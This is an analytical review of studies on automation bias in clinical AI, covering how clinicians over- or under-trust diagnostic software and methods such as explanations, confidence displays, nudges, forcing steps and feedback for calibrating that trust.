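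AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 *Radiology* study of omission errors in breast screening. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when readers had the tool.

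On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. False marks had the opposite effect in the aneurysm study. The mammography tool gives each mark a score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did when they could see the tool's three marks, all of which scored 35 or lower.

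Readers always used the tool in the second round, so they may have become less willing to recall anyone by then. That would also lower detection of the cancers the tool missed and raise specificity. Detection rates for the cancers the tool marked would help settle this, because a general reluctance to recall women should have lowered those too.

### Wrong advice in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that is the usual benchmark for automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the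 table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from right advice, because the experiment compared readings made with right and wrong advice and had no unaided readings. If these radiologists would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly without advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 35 points.

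Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this happens at work.

### Planted errors and the misinformation objection

Qazi and colleagues looked for automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The trial was published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes its design. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o alongside the usual resources. For half of the physicians,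 the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Using the suggestions was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted them. Physicians who received the planted errors averaged 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

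All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether training helps, only that it did not fully protect them.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result was the ordinary effect of misinformation. People who receive false information reason worse, whether it comes from a computer, a colleague or a textbook. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received advice from the same model and the only difference was whether that advice contained errors.

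A control group that received the same planted errors, word for word, under a human expert's name would settle the matter. Zwaan and colleagues would be right if physicians followed the errors equally often under either name, whereas the difference would be specific to automation if they followed them more often when they believed GPT-4o had written them. Sánchez cites an experiment of this kind, in which physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether wrong advice was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. That favours the misinformation explanation, though the errors are no less dangerous to patients.

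The 14-point difference, like the gap in the mammography experiment, could partly reflect help the other group got from correct suggestions. Adding a group with no advice would show whether the planted errors pushed physicians below their normal level.

### Agreement with wrong advice and harm from it

A lung pathology trial shows how much the missing baseline, accuracy without AI, can matter. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order, producing 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it.

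The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 (78%). Only 12 of those 93 were changes from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. In the other 81, the same pathologist had also been wrong about the case without AI, so 78% is not the rate at which pathologists gave in to the software.

Agreement was so common because the software and the pathologists tended to fail on the same slides. Without AI, the pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least 68% of readings of slides that the software also got wrong. Two of the four tasks had only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, so when a pathologist and the software were both wrong, they necessarily gave the same answer, even if the pathologist hadn't seen the prediction.

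The same 12 errors can look trivial or serious, depending on what they are divided by.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often did pathologists end up agreeing with a wrong prediction? | 93 of 120 | 78% |
| How often did a wrong prediction replace a correct diagnosis? | 12 of at most 39 | at least 31% |
| How often did this happen across all assisted readings? | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

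The middle row is the best measure of susceptibility, because only a pathologist who was right without AI can lose a correct answer. The figure of 39 is an upper limit. It combines the 12 lost answers with the 27 readings in which the final diagnosis did not match the wrong prediction, but the pathologist may not have been right without AI in all 27. The 0.2% is low mainly because the software was right 98% of the time. A less accurate model would cause more harm even if pathologists resisted its errors equally well.

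Even the middle figure is imperfect, because pathologists sometimes change their minds between two readings for no clear reason. In at least 19 readings, they went from right to wrong although the AI's prediction was correct. On the other hand, they might have corrected some of their 81 earlier mistakes on a second look if a wrong prediction had not confirmed them.

Hiding the advice from some clinicians gives another baseline. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain interview simulated patients with difficult conditions. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to all 260 consultations but showed its suggestions in only 140, chosen at random. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when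 the doctor could see it and 19 of 47 (40%) when the doctor could not.

Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −3 to 37 points, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a large one.

A study that counts only changed diagnoses can also miss harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) saw breast images with risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. When they classified an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

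### Good advice that clinicians do not use

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found almost no benefit from giving physicians access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases using their usual resources, either alone or with GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

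Physicians would have done much better by copying the model's answers, but the trial did not measure how often they failed to do so because they trusted it too little. Some may have under-trusted the model by rejecting a good answer that contradicted their first impression. Others may have typed a vague question and never seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92%.

Physicians do change their minds when they see advice from software. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and asked four questions about what to do. After each answer, the physicians either read a prepared GPT-4 response or questioned the model themselves, and could then revise their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among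 those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

No group in that trial answered a second time without the model, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written summary describing a subtle ECG abnormality that the physicians had to spot themselves.

Trials with the newer GPT-4o had mixed results on whether clinicians use good advice. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant displayed its suggestions without being asked. After adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Assisted doctors performed about as well as the assistant alone, although the study was too small to rule out a considerable difference. In the later Kenyan trial of AI Consult, however, clinicians often did not act on good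 advice.

### Giving a prediction too little weight

Radiology experiments can measure under-trust more precisely, because researchers control what each reader sees. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

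The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were very confident and fell when they were uncertain. Seeing the predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and harmed those who were confident.

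Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A simplified version of the calculation is

new odds = old odds × *L*^*w*

where *L* is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction and *w* is the weight the radiologist gives it. A weight of 1 uses the prediction fully, and a weight of 0 ignores it.

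Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 0.25, before seeing an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the prediction is independent evidence, the correct odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a 69% chance. If she gives the prediction a weight of only 0.5, she multiplies the odds by 9^0.5 = 3 and arrives at 43%. She has trusted the AI too little, but her estimate has still moved toward the correct one.

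On a second X-ray, suppose most of the AI's evidence comes from a shadow she has already taken into account. Its prediction should then multiply her odds by only 1.5, making the correct chance 27%. If she again multiplies by 3, she gets 43%, which is too high. The same habit makes her under-trust the AI on the first X-ray and over-trust it on the second, so telling her to trust it more would improve her first estimate but worsen her second.

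People outside medicine also often give advice too little weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way from their own estimate to an adviser's. Moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant. General practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk came closer to this, moving about 54% of the way.

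### How reliance changes with use

In routine work, clinicians can learn over months how often a tool is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system who interpreted 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

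The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking. It is impossible to tell which from the acceptance rate without knowing how many of the findings were correct. An 88% acceptance rate would be too high if 75% of the findings were real clots and too low if 97% were.

Repeat scans do not show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of these repeat scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked. Fewer than 4% of patients had a repeat scan, and they are unlikely to be typical.

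Even after years of using the AI, some radiologists rejected half of its positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts to view them agreed with positive findings 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely hovered and among those who hovered most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely hovered bypassed the AI, while those who hovered most examined it critically.

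### Experience, time pressure and checking

Experience protected readers from wrong advice in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, though only five radiologists in the mammography experiment were very experienced. In the study of clot alerts, experience had no clear relationship with agreement with the alerts. The results may differ because the experiments contained many wrong suggestions, and expertise helps most in spotting those.

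Less experienced clinicians also gain more from good advice. In the pathology trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among junior pathologists and 4.4 among senior ones. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant helped most in the hardest cases and helped the doctors who did worst without it more than the others. In the easiest cases, doctors did slightly worse with it. Those comparisons probably exaggerate the differences, because Cusacovich and colleagues used the unaided results to decide which doctors were weak and which cases were hard. A doctor who did badly without the assistant partly through bad luck would seem to improve with it even if it were useless.

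Time pressure seems to make the errors caused by wrong AI advice larger, but not more common. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI, with a time limit for half of the images each time. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, with or without the limit. But under time pressure the experts relied more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they followed wrong advice. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Some earlier experiments found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found the opposite.

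How hard the advice is to check may matter more than either. When software draws a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot and decide within seconds. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But checking a suggested diagnosis for a patient with fever, weight loss and a rash takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis from scratch, so a doctor who needs the suggestion will also find it hard to check.

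This could explain why AI has helped more consistently with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but Sánchez presents it as a hypothesis that the trials did not test. The alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues are some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, because participants kept checking even when checking took more work.

### Ignoring alerts and following suggestions

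A doctor who dismisses dozens of drug warnings in a morning may accept a language model's diagnosis that afternoon. Her experience with each kind of software can explain the difference, which a general attitude to computers cannot. Most of the warnings she has seen were irrelevant, and most of the model's suggestions were probably sensible. In the pathology trial, the display was wrong in only about one of every 44 readings, so pathologists had good reason to trust it and little practice at catching its errors.

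Dismissing an alert and accepting a suggestion also take less effort than the alternatives. A drug warning usually appears after the doctor has chosen a treatment, so she can dismiss it with one click but would have to start again if she followed it. A diagnostic suggestion often appears before she has decided on a diagnosis, so accepting it saves her the work of finding another.

If the timing of advice matters this much, doctors are likely to resist even fluent advice once they have settled on a plan. The Kenyan clinicians often resisted it, perhaps because AI Consult commented on decisions they had already entered. The physicians in the chest-pain trial did change answers they had already given, but they had no patient waiting and no treatment to reverse.

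A drug warning typically names two drugs and a risk, while a language model gives reasons that read like a colleague's. Sánchez considers it plausible that assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers could test this by giving physicians the same wrong diagnosis, either as a bare label or with a confident explanation, and comparing how many accept it.

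## Methods for correcting misplaced trust

Telling clinicians that software makes mistakes may make them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it can also make them less likely to follow good advice. A useful method helps them tell the two apart. In experiments, general distrust can easily look like better judgment, because researchers usually plant far more errors than software makes in practice.

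### Less trust or better judgement

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, whether or not the software is right about them. With the software, she adopts its diagnosis 80% of the time and otherwise gives her own. When the software is right, she is right in 94% of cases (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70). When it is wrong, she is right in 14% (0.20 × 0.70).

A lecture on software errors might make a clinician suspicious of all the software's advice, so that she adopts only 40% of its diagnoses, whether they are right or wrong. With a better method, she would adopt 80% of the right diagnoses but only 40% of the wrong ones.

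| | Accuracy when the software is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall, in a test where half the advice is wrong | Overall, in practice where a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 94% | 14% | 54% | 86% |
| General suspicion | 82% | 42% | 62% | 78% |
| Better at spotting errors | 94% | 42% | 68% | 89% |

General suspicion of the software's advice raises a caregiver's accuracy by eight points in the test but lowers it by eight in practice. Researchers can detect this only if they report results separately for right and wrong advice.

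### Explanations

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 experiment in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this protects clinicians from a bad model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail.

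After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, accuracy was 73%. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
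|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss caused by the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes zero, so the heatmaps may have had no effect, and even at its upper end a third of the loss would have remained.

One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heatmap could highlight low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, know that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, and infer that the model was using age. According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

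Other explanations have also added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested whether reading a model's reasoning helped 28 physicians in Chengdu, China, diagnose rare blood diseases. For each of five patients, the physicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw a list of ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-o1, and finally read the model's step-by-step reasoning. Their scores rose after they saw the list, but the reasoning added no significant gain. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, their answers mostly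 did not improve, and the reasoning did not help. This does not prove that the list misled them, because they may have failed to improve only because it did not include the right diagnosis.

Some studies cannot show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so anything that made people agree with the advice more often would have raised accuracy. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* gave physicians the same explanation with safe and unsafe advice, so they could not use the explanation to tell the two apart.

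### When an explanation makes the answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only when they help people check the answer. Their example is software that decides whether a maze has a way through. If it outputs only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws the path, the person can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. If the line does cross a wall, another path may still exist, so the person may still have to solve the maze.

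Fok and Weld classified 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. Another 21 tests, including one on sepsis treatment, showed no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but it also appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were known, and the five tests with checkable explanations used mazes and question-answering tasks, not patient care.

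Caregivers can check almost all of a drug-dose warning if it shows the patient's latest kidney test result and the recommended dose. An explanation of a sepsis alert lets them check only the inputs, such as a breathing rate that a nurse can count again.

Over-reliance is also partly a choice about how much effort to put into checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard enough to make them worth using. People over-relied more when the explanations were harder to understand, and less when they could earn a larger bonus for accuracy. A hospital that leaves clinicians less time for each patient makes it harder for them to check.

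Citations could make a language model's answers easier to check if doctors open them. But in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers was only weakly related to citation quality.

An explanation can also help when the advice is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training who interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, the AI's explanation moved them towards the correct answer.

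### Confidence displays

Software can also show how confident it is in each piece of advice. Suppose a model shows 95% confidence in every diagnosis but is right only 80% of the time. Doctors who believe the figure will check too little. Changing the display to 80% would make it accurate on average and might make doctors more careful, but they still would not know which diagnoses to doubt. Another model, also right 80% of the time, might show 95% confidence in two-thirds of its diagnoses and 50% in the rest, and be right at those rates. Doctors could then check the 50% group more closely.

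People also infer confidence from language. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* cites a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people put significant trust in confidently worded answers and trusted longer answers more. In the paper's surgical cases, longer answers tended to be less safe.

Making the probabilities accurate did not change what people did in the rain and loan experiments, but people followed the predictions more closely once Nizri and colleagues had adjusted them for the way people perceive risk. The adjustment reverses a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities:

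perceived probability = *p*^γ ÷ [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, people treat a displayed 90% as about 79% and a displayed 5% as about 11%. For a nurse to respond appropriately to an 11% risk of sepsis, the software would have to show her 5%. That would put a false number in the patient's record, and a doctor who compared it with a treatment threshold of 10% would wrongly withhold treatment.

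### Learning to correct a misleading signal

People can learn to correct a confidence signal themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

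| Stated confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

When the AI's confidence was too high, participants became more selective. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end, when they still accepted 92% of its right ones. Reversed confidence, where higher confidence meant an answer was less likely to be right, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants never did much better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This is a concern if long, confident answers really are less safe, because doctors would have to learn a reversed signal.

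Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation of the same form as the one for calibration slope and intercept:

log odds that the AI seems right = *t* + *k* × log odds of its stated confidence

Here *t* is baseline trust and *k* is how strongly a person responds to differences in confidence. After each answer, *t* changes by a learning rate multiplied by the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) and the person's expectation. *k* changes in a similar way.

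Suppose a participant who sees overconfident answers is 90% sure that the AI is right. With the learning rates estimated for that group, a wrong answer lowers the participant's trust, *t*, by 0.41 (0.46 × 0.9), while a right one raises it by only 0.03 (0.29 × 0.1).

Learning would be slower on a ward. The participants saw 50 answers in about nine minutes, and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user could have been right 97% of the time. An emergency nurse who received 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month would need two and a half years to see 50. If the vendor then corrected the model's overconfidence, a nurse who had learned to discount its scores would trust them too little.

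### A nudge with traffic lights

A nudge changes how people see a choice without removing any options. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 physicians who had already been trained in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

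Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry of the same title, three language models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

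Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages the three flawed and three correct recommendations, so it does not show the effect for each kind separately. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was correct, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it lowered scores by five points when the advice was correct, it raised them by about 20 points when the advice was wrong.

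This difference could determine whether the nudge helps. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, a nudge that didn't change scores when the recommendation was correct would raise the average score by about 1.5 points. A nudge that lowered those scores by five points would reduce the average by about 2.5.

A general accuracy figure can change how much physicians trust every recommendation, while the light can direct their attention to particular ones. Testing each cue in a separate group would show which one mattered.

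Other language models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all three models make the same mistake about a rare disease, they may approve the wrong diagnosis with high confidence and turn the light green. The green light could then make physicians less careful when they most need to check. The light also adds another signal to the screen, and a session of about 75 minutes cannot show whether physicians would still notice it after a year.

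### Deciding before seeing the advice

A forcing step hides the software's advice until the clinician has recorded a judgement. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which such steps reduced over-reliance and could improve the joint performance of clinician and software. A radiologist who had marked a possible cancer would have to remove the mark deliberately to follow software that found nothing there. The step also gives the hospital a record of clinicians' initial judgements, which it needs to measure whether they rely on the software appropriately.

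Clinicians who make their own decision before seeing the software's advice can still benefit from it when it is good. In a study in Chengdu, less experienced physicians improved significantly after seeing the model's suggestions, while blood specialists, who started with higher scores, did not. Everyone in the study answered first, so it cannot show whether answering first protected them from bad advice.

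*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. When they changed the rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Unlike an overlooked finding, which a resident can check in the image, trust alone may make her more certain without a second look.

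Forcing steps take time. If recording a first diagnosis takes one minute, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day loses half an hour. A doctor in a hurry may enter anything to see the advice. Committing to an answer could also make her defend it against good advice, in which case the step would lower her reliance on good and bad advice alike.

The method suits image reading and difficult diagnoses, where a clinician is already considering the case, but not deterioration alerts, which are meant to draw attention to a patient nobody is assessing at that moment.

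### Training and disclosure of limits

Even 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from planted errors in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues.

Ventura and colleagues tested a much shorter introduction in their skin-lesion experiment. Some of the 418 participants saw no example predictions beforehand, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction.

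Participants noticed this warning, but it had little effect on the accuracy of their trust. Their ratings of individual predictions differed from those of people who had seen no examples, but not consistently across accuracy measures. Confident and unconfident examples led to similar trust. On average, the type of introduction explained only about 3% of the variation in how closely trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance.

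Telling people that the model often fails on blurred photos would be more useful than a general warning that photos can mislead the AI, because they could then look for blur to judge which predictions might be wrong. Similarly, a nurse can do more with the warning "this score is unreliable when the breathing rate is over four hours old" than with "this score may be inaccurate".

Participants in the skin-lesion study rated 15 predictions without learning which were right, and their trust did not become more accurate. Li and Steyvers's participants were told the correct answer after each of 50 trials and improved markedly. The tasks differed too much for this comparison to prove that feedback caused the difference, but participants without feedback had little information they could use to correct their trust.

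### Feedback from the hospital's own cases

A hospital could regularly show clinicians how its software has performed there. A ward's report might list how many sepsis alerts it received, how many of the flagged patients developed sepsis, and how many patients developed it without an alert. The last figure matters because staff who see only false alerts may not realise how often the software misses patients with sepsis.

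Clinicians rarely learn in the course of their work whether an alert was right. The nurse may have gone home, or the patient may have moved to another unit, before anyone knows. Because successful treatment can make a correct alert look false, someone also has to review the chart, and even then the answer may be uncertain.

Small numbers also make a single ward's PPV hard to estimate. If three of a ward's 20 alerts in a month were true, the observed PPV is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Staff could easily mistake a chance drop in PPV for a decline in the model's performance. Combining data from several wards gives a steadier figure but can hide a unit where the software performs badly.

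Feedback should also cover each kind of advice separately. If prescribers learned only that most of their drug-alert overrides were appropriate, they might dismiss even more kidney warnings. Separate figures for kidney, allergy and duplicate-drug warnings would show them which kinds deserve more attention.

A hospital could give staff faster feedback by having them practice on old cases whose outcomes are known. Staff would see the information available at the time of an alert, decide what to do and then learn what happened. The practice set should contain the same share of false alerts as the ward. If half of the practice alerts were true but only one in seven was true on the ward, staff would learn to trust the software too much.

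## Dividing decisions between software and clinicians

Methods for correcting trust help clinicians who have to weigh the software's advice. A hospital can also decide in advance which decisions to give to the software and which to leave to people. This can save clinicians a lot of work, but it changes how they judge the remaining cases and how much practice they get.

### Four stages of a decision

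*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering data, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At higher levels, it suggests an action and waits for approval, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone.

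| | Gathering data | Interpreting it | Choosing what to do | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert to a nurse | Staff and software | Software | Nurse and physician | Staff |
| Automatic call to a rapid response team | Staff and software | Software | Software for the call, the team for treatment | Software calls, the team treats |
| Autonomous reading of eye photographs | Staff take the photographs | Software | Software decides who needs a specialist | Staff arrange the visit |

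The same risk score could produce the alert in the first row or the call in the second. In the second row, no nurse decides whether the team should come, as at the New Jersey hospitals that send alerts straight to response teams.

The third row leaves more of the decision to the software, because no clinician checks its conclusion. Sánchez describes a trial in which such software screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% without a specialist reading the photographs. The task suits automation because it involves one disease and one kind of image, and a false positive usually leads only to an eye examination.

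How far to automate the last two stages depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At Tufts, about one in seven patients with a sepsis alert had sepsis. That may be enough for software to send a nurse to the bedside, but it would be a poor basis for ordering antibiotics automatically.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes giving software more authority in steps, as its results justify it. The software would first only raise alerts, then recommend actions, and finally take limited actions under supervision. The paper offers no outcome data, and good results at one step don't fully show that the software is ready for the next. When software only raises alerts, staff can catch its mistakes before they reach a patient, so its record partly reflects their checking.

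### Four ways to share the cases

A hospital also has to decide which cases people will see at all.

| Arrangement | Example | What people still do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises on every case | AI Consult in Kenya | Decide every case | They follow bad advice or ignore good advice |
| Software sorts the cases | Scans with a suspected lung clot move up the queue | Decide every case, some sooner or more carefully | They give too little attention to cases ranked low |
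| Software decides the clear cases | Autonomous reading of eye photographs | Decide the rest | Nobody sees the software's mistakes |
| Software acts unless someone stops it | Rochester's COVID test order, which added infection precautions | Cancel the action if it is wrong | They notice too late or not at all |

Software that advises on every case saves clinicians little work, because they still have to consider each case and must also read the advice. Software that ranks cases saves work only if clinicians spend less effort on the low-ranked ones. Letting software decide the clear cases can save the most work.

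Letting software act unless a person vetoes it suits actions that are urgent and easy to reverse. Unneeded infection precautions, for example, are a nuisance, but staff can lift them. A veto is of little use if the person has no time to use it. In Shanghai, a prescription goes out if the pharmacist has not answered within 30 seconds, and a similar time limit on orders placed by software would let many through unread. Blocking an order is also an action, and in the Philadelphia trial it delayed treatment that some patients needed.

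### When to pass a case to a person

Software that decides some cases needs a rule for passing on the others. The usual rule compares expected errors. Let *S* be the software's expected error on a case, *P* the person's expected error on the same case, and *c* the cost of the person's time in the same units. The software should pass the case on if

*S* > *P* + *c*

Suppose a hospital considers a radiologist's reading worthwhile if it prevents at least two errors per 100 scans, so *c* is two percentage points. The error rates below are invented.

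| Scan | Software's error | Radiologist's error | Radiologist's error plus cost of time | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and typical | 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | Software |
| Blurred | 20% | 19% | 21% | Software |
| Scar from an operation recorded only in the notes | 15% | 8% | 10% | Radiologist |

On the clear scan, the radiologist is more accurate, but not by enough to justify her time. On the blurred scan, the software is very unsure and the radiologist would do hardly any better, so the patient probably needs a new scan. A simpler rule that sent her every uncertain case would waste her time on this one. On the third scan, she can read the notes and recognise the scar.

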